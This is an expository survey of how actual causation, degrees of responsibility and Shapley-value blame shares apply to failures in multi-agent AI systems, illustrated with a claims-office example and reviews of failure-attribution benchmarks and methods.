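The office behaves as before, since the proposal is still wrong whenever at least one reader errs. In the bad run, N is 0 because both readers erred. If we freeze N at 0 and correct reader A, the proposal comes out right. Reader A's error is now a full cause, while reader B's is not part of any cause. If we instead add three nodes, for "only A", "only B" and "both", each reader's error becomes a full cause.

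Halpern discusses the same construction for a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started, and he considers it a feature of the definition. In his view, a modeller who adds such nodes is interested in how the outcome came about, and the fire would have had a different history with lightning alone. A modeller who adds only one node is asking only whether lightning was responsible, so it is reasonable that the match no longer counts as a cause.

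This reply works for an investigator with no stake in the answer. It works less well if different firms supply the two readers, because reader B's supplier could clear its product by adding N to the map. One safeguard is to require evidence that a node stands for a real event. The nodes that show which sum the writer used describe an event in the office, whereas N only restates the values of A and B. The firms could also agree on the map before anything goes wrong.

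Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on the range of possible values. Suppose 19 agents vote 17–2 to pay a claim. Under the older definitions, the two dissenters did not cause the decision to pay. But if the agents could also have voted to refer the claim to a human, the dissenters become causes, even though nobody chose that option. If eight of the majority had voted to refer, the count would have been nine to pay, two to reject and eight to refer, and one dissenter switching to referral would then have tied the vote. The 2015 definition avoids this result because, under it, we can't change the eight other votes.

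Considering what is normal can rule out some strange verdicts about causes. Suppose a tester inserts an error into a claim only when the checker is running, and the checker catches it. If we keep the inserted error in place and switch off the checker, the office makes a wrong payment, so running the checker counts as a cause of the correct payment. This is strange because without the checker there would have been no error to catch. The verdict relies on a situation in which the tester breaks their own rule by inserting an error while the checker is off. Halpern and Hitchcock's approach excludes that situation because it is less normal than what happened.

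Considering normality does not always correct the older definitions. Suppose an engineer flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin further on. If the model has variables for whether each track is blocked, the flip is a cause of the train's arrival under the older definitions, because it would have mattered if the left track had been blocked. A blocked track is abnormal, so considering normality rules out the flip as a cause. But if both tracks are blocked, the older definitions make the flip a cause of the train's failure to arrive, and normality does not rule this out, because the imagined clear track is more normal than the actual blocked one. The 2015 definition gives the expected answer in both cases, which is that the flip is not a cause. With variables for which track the train took, however, the flip is a cause of the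 train's arrival even under the 2015 definition, and normality is again needed to rule it out.

Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, and that the best he can do is show it to be useful. A report on a failed run should therefore include the causal map and any assumptions about what is normal, along with the verdict on what caused the failure.

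### Agents that act over time

In the examples so far, each component acts once. AI agents often act many times, see only part of what is happening, and adapt to what others have done. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends the definitions to such agents. The model in the title has several agents acting in steps, each with its own limited observations. The paper gives each agent an "information state", which contains whatever the agent bases its next decision on.

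One of their examples shows a weakness of the but-for test. An assassin poisons a victim's water at the first of two chances, but would have used the second if they had held back. Similarly, an AI agent might send a wrong payment at step 1, but would have tried again at step 2 if the first attempt had failed. To prevent the payment, we have to change step 1 and also stop the second attempt. The but-for cause therefore consists of sending the payment at step 1 and not sending it at step 2, although it is strange to say that not sending a payment helped to cause it. The 2015 definition handles this better because it holds step 2 fixed as it happened, with nothing sent, and identifies step 1 as the cause.

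Another example is a problem for the 2015 definition. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. If we hold the assassin's choice fixed and move the antidote to the wine, the victim survives, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death. But the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, because the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote.

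Triantafyllou and colleagues draw two requirements from these examples:

- Counterfactual eligibility: an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined run as in the real one.
- Actual cause-witness minimality: the cause and the actions held fixed must be minimal when taken together, so the investigator can't fix an action that would have been a sufficient cause alone.

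Their own definition starts with a minimal set of actions that would have changed the outcome. It then divides these actions by whether each agent's information would have stayed the same. Actions taken on unchanged information form the cause, and the others are conditions that the investigator holds fixed. With the repeated payment, step 1 is the cause and step 2 is a condition. In the poisoning, the assassin's action is enough to form a cause, so the bodyguard's action is not part of it. The verdicts on the bad run stay the same.

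The degree of responsibility can also make an agent look less responsible because it was ready to act more than once. In the version that Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt, an agent's score is the number of its actions in the cause, divided by the total number of actions in the cause and the conditions. An agent that would have sent the wrong payment only once scores 1, but one that was ready to try again scores 1/2. Their alternative leaves an agent's own conditions out of the count, so both agents score 1. It also takes a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome, instead of using only the one that gives the agent the highest score. A cause that the agent took no part in counts as 0 and can lower its average.

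#### Results from a card game

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions on a version of the card game Goofspiel for two teams of two. In each round, a prize card is turned up, every player plays a card, and the team with the higher total scores the prize card's value. They looked in 50 games at each hand size, from four to eight cards, for the plays that caused one team not to win.

With six cards each, the team's two players made 12 plays in a game. In at least half of these games, the 2015 definition included two or more plays that violated counterfactual eligibility, and the but-for test included three or more. Correcting the violations changed the players' scores by a total of 50% to 112% in the most affected games, depending on the scoring method, but the typical change was smaller. Because the requirements come from the same paper as the experiment, the results measure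 how often the definitions disagree and can't establish which of them is right.

A separate game, in which each player had five cards, ended in a 0–0 draw. Even with a limit of four actions, the search found 19 combinations of a cause, a changed action and a set of fixed conditions under which the team would have won. Most of the responsibility moved from one player to the other as the scoring method took more of this information into account. A tool that reports a single cause of a long run may therefore be reporting one of many, and its users should know how it selects that cause.

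### Causes and strategies in games

An investigator can also ask who had the power to prevent the outcome. Kerkhove and colleagues connect this question to causation by translating a causal model into a game. Agents move in the order of their positions in the graph, and choosing an action in the game corresponds to an intervention in the model. In the claims office, the readers and the checker would move first, followed by the writer and the approver. Each sequence of choices leads to a different end state, so the game has 2⁵ = 32 end states.

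A group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome if the group could have prevented it by acting differently while everyone else followed their equations. The group must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller group within it could have prevented the outcome, though the paper's statement of the result leaves this implicit. The two readers' actions were a but-for cause of the wrong payment because they could have prevented it together, but neither could have done so alone. The checker and reader A don't qualify as a group because the checker could have prevented the payment without reader A.

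The translation can't be used to find causes that require freezing other variables, because it works for them only if the investigator already knows which variables to freeze. Each game also covers only one setting of the random inputs, and the method doesn't yet allow for chance or feedback loops.

Baier and colleagues use games to separate two kinds of responsibility that the but-for test does not distinguish. A group of players is causally responsible if a different strategy would have prevented the outcome, given what the others actually did. It is strategically responsible if, with the information it had, it could have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. Suppose two players secretly choose heads or tails, and their choices differ. Each is causally responsible for the mismatch because switching would have made the choices match, but neither is strategically responsible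 because neither knew what the other would choose.

This distinction separates the checker from the approver in a claims office where the approver can ignore the checker's verdict. Both caused the wrong payment in the bad run. The approver would certainly have prevented it by refusing to sign, but an objection from the checker might not have, because the approver could still have signed.

### The cost of finding causes

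Finding actual causes is hard in the worst case. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed set of variables to freeze, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For a set of events, the computer must also show that no smaller set would be enough, which puts the problem in a harder class called D^P. Both problems are easier than their counterparts under the older definitions. Chockler and Halpern show that computing the degree of responsibility is harder still in general, because it requires finding the smallest number of changes.

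Baier and colleagues report that checking whether a group is responsible in their games takes polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. But the game can be enormous. A run with 30 yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion (2³⁰) possible sequences, while the equations for the same run might fit on a page.

For a real AI organisation, the number of reruns is likely to be the main limit. Testing each of 30 steps for a but-for cause takes 30 reruns, if each step has one obvious alternative. Finding a joint cause like the two readers' errors requires testing every pair, which takes another 435. Trying every set of frozen steps for one event could take 2²⁹ reruns, or about 537 million. Language models require more reruns because their answers vary, so the investigator has to repeat each test, and because a message has many possible alternatives.

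Triantafyllou and colleagues searched exhaustively for causes, but only in small games and only up to a limited size. They also assumed they knew every agent's policy and every random input. An investigator without that knowledge faces a further problem that more computing power would not solve, because models that predict the same behaviour can imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular run.

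## Dividing credit and blame among components

A firm that wants to split the cost of a wrong payment among its suppliers needs shares that add up to 1. The degrees of responsibility in the bad run add up to 4, so the firm can't use them. The usual way to calculate suitable shares is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide what a group of players earns by cooperating.

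### The Shapley value

The method treats the components as players and needs a number v(S) for every coalition (set of players) S. For a failed run, we can let the components in S behave as they did in that run and replace each of the others with a faultless one. We then set v(S) to 1 if the payment still comes out wrong, and to 0 otherwise.

The players then join one at a time, and each receives the change in v that it causes by joining. Because that change can depend on who joined earlier, the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. With n players, the share of player i is

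φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. According to Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, this is the only way of dividing the whole total that meets three conditions:

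- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the total is the sum of two scores, each player's share is the sum of its shares of the two.

In the bad run, the players are the two readers and the checker, while the writer and the approver follow their equations. We start with a faultless office and replace its faultless components with the real ones, one at a time.

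| Order of joining | Component that makes the payment wrong |
|---|---|
| A, B, checker | Checker |
| B, A, checker | Checker |
| A, checker, B | Checker |
| B, checker, A | Checker |
| Checker, A, B | Reader A |
| Checker, B, A | Reader B |

The checker changes the result in four of the six orders, so its share of the blame is 2/3 and each reader's is 1/6. The checker's share is larger because a wrong payment can't happen without the checker's lapse, whereas either reader's wrong sum is enough to meet the other condition.

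Additivity lets the office total each component's shares over many runs. In 36 of the 38 wrong payments per thousand claims, only one reader errs, so that reader and the checker get 1/2 each and the other reader gets nothing. The other 2 are like the bad run. The checker's shares add up to about 19.3 wrong payments and each reader's to about 9.3.

### Leave-one-out scoring

A cheaper score compares the full set of players with the set that lacks one of them:

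v(all players) − v(all players except i)

In the bad run, leave-one-out scoring gives the checker 1 and each of the two readers 0. This method expresses the but-for test as a number, so it also fails to detect two errors when either alone would spoil the proposal.

It can assign too much blame as well as too little. Applied to the average rate of wrong payments, it blames each component for the wrong payments that repairing that component would prevent, which is 18 in a thousand for each of the two readers and 38 in a thousand for the checker. These add up to 74 in a thousand, although the office makes only 38 wrong payments in a thousand.

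Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found both faults in a simulation. Four agents repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower level, and the team gains a point if enough of them choose the lower one and loses a point otherwise. All four always choose the upper level. If only one agent is needed on the lower level, any of them could have fixed the problem alone, and leave-one-out scoring assigns more total blame than the shortfall. If two are needed, no agent could have fixed it alone, so none gets any blame. The Shapley value distributed exactly the shortfall in every version. The Banzhaf index, a related measure that gives all coalitions equal weight, assigned too much blame when two agents were needed. It also assigns too much in the bad run, with 3/4 for the checker and 1/4 for each reader.

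### How the choice of nodes changes the shares

We could reasonably add the approver to the list of players, because the approver could have refused to sign. A faultless approver would reject a wrong proposal whatever the checker reported. We could also add the writer, assuming that a faultless writer would check the readers' sums, or we could merge the readers into one reading team.

| Players | Checker | Approver | Writer | Readers together |
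|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers and the checker | 2/3 | – | – | 1/3 (1/6 each) |
| The same, plus the approver | 5/12 | 5/12 | – | 1/6 (1/12 each) |
| The same, plus the approver and the writer | 3/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 (1/20 each) |
| One reading team and the checker | 1/2 | – | – | 1/2 |

The readers made the same two mistakes in every row, but their joint share of the blame ranges from a tenth to a half. A firm that supplied both would want the office to count them separately and to add as many other players as possible.

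Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for the features of a prediction model when one feature is an exact copy of another. Counting the copy as a player changes the other features' shares too, even though the model makes the same predictions. If the original feature is sensitive, such as a person's race, two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different numbers.

Some of this happens because shares must add up to 1, so a new player can receive a share only if others receive less. The degree of responsibility has no such constraint, and the checker keeps its score of 1 when the approver joins the list.

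Merging the readers is different because it also changes the degree of responsibility, from 1/2 for each reader to 1 for the reading team. The team is the right player if one supplier would fix both readers with a single update, and the separate readers are the right players if the office would have to fix them one at a time. An office can therefore defend its choice of players by pointing to what someone could repair or replace.

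The office also has to state what "faultless" means for each player, because no formula can determine this. If a faultless approver just copies the checker correctly, as the job in this office seems to require, then the real approver was faultless and gets no blame. The 5/12 share assumes a higher standard for the approver than copying the checker (H = K).

Game theorists have proposed versions of the value that take structure into account. Guillermo Owen's version, from 1977, divides the total first among groups and then within each group. If the readers form one group, the checker gets 1/2 and each reader gets 1/4. Someone still has to choose the groups. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to count only the orders in which causes join before their effects. This is meant to give a cause the importance it would otherwise share with a feature derived from it. In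 the game with the approver, this rule gives the approver 5/6 and the checker nothing, because the checker always joins while a faultless approver is still in place to stop the payment, so its joining never changes the result. Counting only the opposite orders gives the checker 5/6 and the approver nothing.

### The cost of testing every coalition

n players can form 2ⁿ coalitions, counting the empty one, so three players can form 8 and seven can form 128. Each coalition may require one or more new runs of the system.

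*HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of coalitions of agents to evaluate with DAG-Shapley, named after the directed acyclic graph, a graph whose arrows form no loops. Its share-trading system has seven agents in three layers. Three analysts study news, prices and company accounts. Three more agents turn the analyses into an optimistic, a pessimistic and a neutral outlook, without access to the raw data. A trader then decides based on the outlooks. The value of a coalition is its Sharpe ratio, which is its return above a risk-free rate divided by how much its returns vary.

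The method saves work in two ways:

1. It discards every coalition that cannot produce a trade. A usable coalition needs the trader, at least one analyst and a path between them, which here means at least one outlook agent. There are 7 possible sets of analysts and 7 of outlook agents, so 49 of the 128 coalitions remain, and the others get a value of zero.
2. It stores each agent's output and uses it again whenever the agent would receive the same input. The three analysts run once each. The outlook agents run once for each of the 7 sets of analysts, and the trader runs 49 times. That makes 3 + 21 + 49 = 73 calls to the language model.

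Testing all 128 coalitions separately would take 448 calls. Discarding some coalitions reduces this to 217, and also reusing outputs brings the total reduction to 83.7%. Xia and colleagues report that the shares matched those from the full calculation exactly in every case they evaluated.

That exactness depends on two assumptions. The first is that a coalition that never trades has a value of zero. This is a convention, because its returns don't vary and calculating its Sharpe ratio would require dividing by zero. The second is that an agent always gives the same answer to the same input, so its outputs can be reused. Xia and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to 0, but that doesn't guarantee identical answers.

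The reduction in calls also depends on treating an absent agent as removed. If a competent substitute replaced every absent agent, as in the claims office, all 128 coalitions would produce a trade and the first step could discard none. Larger layers would still require many calls. With ten analysts, ten outlook agents and one trader, the same method would need more than a million.

HiveMind uses each agent's share of the credit to improve the agents. Every five trading days, it finds the agent with the lowest share. If that share is below a threshold, a language model reviews the agent's successes and failures and adds the lessons to the agent's prompt. Xia and colleagues tested this on Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia stocks from October 2024 to March 2025, in two periods of about three months. Returns on all four stocks were higher than with fixed prompts in both periods. Meta's return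 rose from 4.44% to 13.72% in the first period, and Nvidia's loss shrank from 41.71% to 21.81% in the second, though holding Nvidia would have lost 20.71%. The experiment didn't test rewriting a randomly chosen agent's prompt, so the improvement could have come from rewriting any agent's prompt rather than from choosing the right agent.

Testing only a sample of the coalitions also reduces the computation. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes SHARP, a method for training teams of agents, as working this way. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which introduces SHARP, reports average gains of 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over other multi-agent methods on four benchmarks. Those figures show that the credit was useful for training, but they don't measure how accurately SHARP divided it.

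### Shares from a single run

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid testing coalitions altogether. Their Semantic Shapley Value uses only the trace of one run and a marking scheme for the final answer. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the statements in the answer that earn or lose points, with their weights. A correct diagnosis might be worth 10 points.
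2. Trace each scored statement back through the run. A language model decides whether each statement on the way was new, carried over from an earlier one or derived from several, and which agent was responsible for it.
3. Find the smallest sets of agents that were together enough to support the scored statement. Drop any set that contains a smaller sufficient set.
4. Let a coalition earn the statement's weight if it contains at least one of the remaining sets. Divide the weight by the Shapley formula, and add up each agent's shares over all the statements.

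The simplest example has five agents. A supplies a background fact, and B supplies a key piece of evidence. C rewrites the evidence as a prompt, and D combines the fact and the evidence into a longer summary. E uses the evidence to write the only statement that scores points. In the trace, two sets of agents appear to support that statement, {B, E} and {B, C, E}. Since B and E are enough without C, the second set is discarded. B and E each get half the weight, and A, C and D get nothing, however much text they produced.

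How to divide credit is less obvious when there are several ways to support a statement. In a medical example, either agent C alone or agents A and B together can support a diagnosis worth 10 points. Splitting the points evenly between the two routes would give C 5 points and the others 2.5 each. The Shapley formula gives C about 6.67 and the others about 1.67 each, because C needs no partner.

#### Accuracy and savings

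Jiang, Zhu and Zhu compared their shares with ordinary Shapley values on 50 cases from HealthBench, a collection of medical questions with detailed marking schemes. Three agents worked on separate parts of each question, and the system merged their answers. The researchers scored all seven non-empty coalitions to get the ordinary values. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and about 0 when unrelated.

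| Method | Rank correlation | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring every coalition | 1 (the baseline) | 95.9 |
| Semantic Shapley Value | 0.814 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| A language model's direct estimate of the shares | 0.479 | 13.7 |

The last row is a reason for caution about methods such as LLM-MCA, in which a language model reads the whole conversation and assesses each agent's credit, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic*.

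The paper's abstract gives the saving as 85.7% and its introduction gives 93.3%. Both are correct but come from different experiments. With three agents, one run replaces seven, which saves 6/7, or 85.7%. In an additional test with four agents, one run replaces fifteen, and the number of calls falls by 93.3%, from 207.0 to 13.8. The rank correlation in that test was only 0.665. The percentage saved depends only on the number of coalitions, so it would keep rising with more agents even if the shares became useless.

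Even the 0.814 comes from favourable conditions. Jiang and colleagues chose a workflow in which the agents did not interact, so that the two kinds of value should agree in theory. They also left out items on which the model marking the answers gave inconsistent marks over three attempts. In a sample of 15 cases, the marks were inconsistent on 5.34% of items for the full team's answer and on 22.33% for at least one coalition, even at temperature 0.

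The links found in the second step held up better. The experimenters deleted the supposed sources of a statement from an agent's input and ran that agent again. In 149 of 160 tests, the statement then appeared much less often than when they had only reworded the input. This confirms most of the links the method found but can't show how many it missed. In one case, two agents identified a skin infection, but the method credited only one of them.

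The choice of model for the tracing has a limited effect on how the agents rank. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with four others, the links sometimes had almost nothing in common with the original ones, but the rankings still had correlations of at least 0.816. The sizes of the shares varied more, so the method is safer for ranking agents than for assigning each one an exact share of the credit or blame.

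#### Small shares and large damage

In a second experiment, the researchers inserted errors into each agent's work and measured how far the final score fell. Across four workflows of five agents each, the average rank correlation between these drops and the shares was 0.868 for moderate or severe errors and 0.612 for mild ones.

An agent's share of the credit did not match the damage from corrupting it when the agent contributed little but controlled the final output. One workflow had several specialists and a last agent that only merged and formatted their work. That agent's share was very low because it added no content, yet the workflow's score collapsed when the experimenters corrupted the agent. In a workflow where each agent passed its work to the next, sabotaging almost any of them caused serious damage, whatever its share.

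A firm that used the shares to decide which agents to protect would therefore leave the last one unprotected. The claims office has a similar problem. The wrong amount in the bad run passed from the readers through the writer to the payment, and the checker added nothing to it. A method that follows statements could easily give the checker no share, although the ordinary Shapley value gives it 2/3. The office can find such components only by testing what happens when they fail.

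### Blaming the agents that do the most work

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object that the Shapley value can assign more blame to agents that contribute more to a task. For example, suppose that every combination of HiveMind's agents that could trade lost the same amount. The trader would get 9/14 of the blame (64%) only because no combination can trade without it, and each of the other six agents would get about 6%. HiveMind would then pick the trader's prompt for rewriting, although these losses are no evidence that the trader made a mistake.

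The objection is much weaker if each component is compared with a faultless one instead of with its absence. An agent that made no mistakes then adds nothing to any coalition and gets no blame, however much work it did. Triantafyllou and colleagues define blame this way, comparing what agents did with the best they could have done. A reader that handles nine times as many claims as another with the same error rate will still get about nine times the blame, but the office can correct for this by dividing each reader's blame by the number of claims it handled. It is harder to say what a faultless agent would have done. Adding up a column of receipts has a right answer, but there may be no agreed standard for a forecast of Nvidia's share price.

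Errors in tracing can also bring back blame for merely taking part. In one HealthBench case, the answer lost points under the marking scheme because it did not clearly oppose an unproven treatment. None of the three agents had opposed it, but the Semantic Shapley Value put the whole penalty on the one that had discussed the treatment and urged extreme caution.

A more serious problem is that an agent's Shapley share of the blame can rise when it does better. In a variant of the file format example, the two agents score 3 if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one and 0 if they differ. The first agent uses the old format and the second uses the new one, so they score 0. The shortfall is 3, and the second agent's share of it is 0.5. If the second agent switches to the old format, the score rises to 1 and the shortfall falls to 2, but the second agent's share doubles to 1. This is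 because the first agent can no longer raise the score to 3 by changing format alone. An agent trained to minimise its blame would therefore learn not to adapt to its partner in this way.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this while also distributing the whole shortfall, treating equal contributors equally and giving no blame to agents that never make a difference. Their own method, average participation, doesn't always distribute the whole shortfall. For each group of agents, it calculates how much the group could have improved the result and splits that amount equally among the members that can make a difference to at least one group. It then averages over all the groups. In the bad run, the checker gets 1/3 of the blame and each reader gets 4/21, which leaves 2/7 unassigned. The method guarantees that better performance never raises an agent's blame only if the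 set of agents that can make a difference stays the same. Leave-one-out scoring guarantees this even when that set changes, but it gives the readers no blame.

Uncertainty about the agents' behaviour creates a similar choice. In simulations by Triantafyllou and colleagues, Shapley shares based on the best estimate of that behaviour typically blamed an agent too much, and the excess grew as the estimates got worse. Giving each agent the lowest blame that fits the evidence can prevent this, but it leaves more of the total blame unassigned.

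Qi, Schölkopf and Jin score each action separately instead of dividing a total. An action's blameworthiness is how much it raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with a reference action, reduced if the action also saved money or time. Suppose the claims office could have used a human reader with an error rate of 2% instead of reader A. The rate of wrong payments would have been 0.0236 instead of 0.038, so the blameworthiness of choosing reader A is 0.0144 before any reduction for its lower cost. This score does not grow merely because reader A is indispensable or busy. But it applies to the decision to use reader A, and the scores for several such decisions need not add up to the total. The office therefore could not use them to split the cost of a wrong payment.

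## Naming the responsible agent and step from a log

An engineer with a failed run often only wants to know which agent and step to look at first. Researchers call the task of finding them "failure attribution". Most methods give the run's log to a language model, which names one agent and one step. Whether its answer is right depends on how the benchmark defines a responsible step, and benchmarks define this differently.

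### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. A run can contain several such mistakes, so they choose the earliest:

t* = the smallest t for which the run failed, but would have succeeded with the mistake at step t corrected

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*. This method applies the but-for test to each step separately, then uses a rule to choose among the steps that pass.

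In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the earliest step after which every feasible continuation of the run fails. A mistake isn't decisive as long as a later agent whose job is to catch it can still do so. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to notice, they blame the verifier.

Suppose that in the claims office only reader A errs, and the checker misses the error. Reader A is responsible under the first definition, because correcting reader A's sum would have led to the right payment and nothing went wrong earlier. The checker is responsible under the second, because the office could still have recovered until the checker passed the proposal. After that, failure was inevitable, since the approver always follows the checker. Both events pass the but-for test, and the definitions differ only in which one they select. A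 tool that always named the reader in such runs would score 100% under the first definition and 0% under the second.

Each definition also leaves room for judgement. Zhang and colleagues say that the steps after the corrected one are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that means later agents make no mistakes, correcting the first mistake in a run would nearly always lead to success, even if that mistake was harmless, so the decisive step would just be the first mistake. If later agents can still err as they did, neither reader is decisive in the bad run, and the earliest step that passes the test is the writer's proposal. Someone who doesn't consider combining two wrong sums a mistake would have to blame the checker.

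The problem with the second definition is that language models are unpredictable, so a run might still be able to succeed until the last step. Judging each agent by its job avoids this, but someone then has to decide what the job includes. If the office expected its approver to read every proposal, the blame would move from the checker to the approver.

### The Who&When logs and their labels

Who&When, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built, has two subsets. For the first, an algorithm called CaptainAgent created 126 systems, one per question, and each produced one log of at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents that can browse the web and read files, and have up to 130 steps. The paper's "127 systems" are therefore 126 small teams and Magentic-One, so results on the long logs describe only one system.

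Three experts labelled the logs in three rounds:

1. They divided the logs among themselves. For each log, one expert named the agent, the step and the reason for the failure, and recorded whether they were certain.
2. They discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, without settling any by majority vote.
3. Each expert reviewed labels made by another, and they discussed any discrepancies.

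Labelling the logs took 84.3 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. To decide whether a web-browsing agent had missed something, for example, an expert had to visit the same websites and look for it. The experts were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they still disagreed on some of these when they voted on one another's cases. Each log first went to only one expert, so the procedure doesn't measure how often two experts would independently choose the same step across the whole dataset.

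Chen and colleagues do report such a measure for their TraceElephant benchmark. Before the experts discussed their labels, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. In both projects, all three experts agreed on every final label, but they could still be wrong. The Who&When labels are informed judgements about what would have happened, and the labelling procedure did not include rerunning the systems to check them.

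### Three ways to use a language model as a judge

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods:

- Whole log at once: the model reads everything, then names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

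The table shows the results for GPT-4o, averaged over the two subsets and over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's abstract reports that "the best method" identified the agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%, but these figures come from two different methods. Reading the whole log at once was best for finding the agent but worse than guessing for finding the step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model needs broad context to compare agents but has trouble locating details in a long text. On the long logs, however, reading everything at once put the model within five steps of the labelled step in 43.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for going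 step by step.

Naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the step. An agent may speak many times, so a judge can choose the wrong step but still name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. Random guessing is also a weak baseline. In the long logs, the web-browsing agent made the decisive error more often than any of the other four agents, so a judge that always blamed it would be right at least a fifth of the time, compared with 12% for random guesses.

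When the model combined two methods, first choosing an agent from the whole log and then going through only that agent's steps, it found the correct step in 12.28% of the long logs, compared with 7.90% when it went through every step. All three methods correctly identified which agent was most often responsible across the long logs. An office can therefore use many unreliable verdicts together to help decide which agent to repair, provided that the judge's mistakes aren't consistently biased towards or against one agent.

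### Abduct, act, predict

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, ask the judge to reason through a counterfactual before it answers. Their prompt has three parts, which follow the same order as the counterfactual calculation for the claims office:

1. Abduct: infer the hidden reason for a suspicious action. Reader A might have skipped a receipt because it took it for a duplicate.
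2. Act: state the smallest correction, such as including the receipt.
3. Predict: imagine the next three to five turns and decide whether the task would now succeed.

The judge repeats this for each possible error and names the earliest one whose correction leads to success. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, it found 47.46% of the decisive steps in the short logs and 29.31% in the long ones. The same model found 16.67% and 12.07% when it read the whole log without this guidance.

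| Version of the prompt | Steps found, short logs | Steps found, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 47.46% | 29.31% |
| Without "abduct" | 41.11% | 20.69% |
| Without "predict" | 40.32% | 17.24% |
| Without step numbers in the log | 17.78% | – |

The last row makes it hard to attribute the improvement to causal reasoning. Weng and colleagues also put a label such as "Step 12" before each turn, and without these labels the causal prompt beat the plain one by only about one percentage point on the short logs. The model may have identified the faulty turn but miscounted its position, which would also explain why its accuracy in naming the agent barely changed. The ablations don't test a plain prompt with numbered steps, which would settle this.

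The scores are also uncertain. Another test in the paper, which appears to have the same design, gives lower averages of 43.81% and 23.10%. Weng and colleagues say that an AI system, DeepScientist, did about 95% of the work, including the experiments and the writing, and advise readers to evaluate the findings critically.

### Ranking steps by their estimated effects

The causal discovery algorithm of Ma and colleagues also ranks the steps suspected of causing a failure. Each step's score combines its estimated effect on the failure along every path in the graph, the simulated gain from performing it perfectly, and the method's confidence. The method found the decisive step in 36.2% of the short logs and 18.2% of the long ones.

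Removing any part of the method lowered its accuracy on the short logs. Accuracy fell most, to 22.3%, when the method no longer accounted for the context of the run, such as the difficulty of the task. Without the simulated corrections, it fell to 30.4%.

On the short logs, Ma and colleagues' method named the right agent 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 54.33% of the time when given the whole log. This contradicts their claim that the method beats every baseline on every measure. The method and the baselines may also have been tested on different logs. Ma and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 10% for validation, which leaves about 18 logs for testing, but their baseline scores are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published for the full dataset.

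### How CHIEF searches backwards

CHIEF, the system by Wang and colleagues, has a language model write a standard for each subtask before it searches its graph of a run. The standard includes the subtask's goal, what it needed from earlier subtasks, the evidence to check and the conditions for success. The model then starts from the last subtask and looks for subtasks that missed their standard, then for agents within them that went wrong, and finally for individual faulty steps.

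This produces a list of suspect steps, many of which may only have passed on an earlier error. If a step received valid inputs and still produced a wrong output, CHIEF blames that step. If its inputs were already wrong, CHIEF traces the data back to the step that first turned a correct input into an incorrect output. It also discards errors that a later step corrected. If only reader A errs in the claims office, the writer's proposal would miss its standard, but CHIEF would trace the wrong sum in the writer's input back to reader A.

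| Version of CHIEF | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log, no graph | 61.11% | 13.49% | 50.00% | 5.17% |
| Graph and backward search | 61.11% | 34.12% | 51.72% | 22.41% |
| Graph and screening | 65.07% | 26.98% | 50.00% | 22.41% |
| Complete system | 76.80% | 52.00% | 77.59% | 29.31% |

On the long logs, adding only the search or only the screening to the graph gave about the same agent accuracy as the plain log. Adding both raised it by more than 25 points. This could happen if the screening works only on a good list of suspects, and the search alone can't distinguish sources from symptoms. Every version with the search or the screening also had the graph, so the experiment can't show whether the two would work without it.

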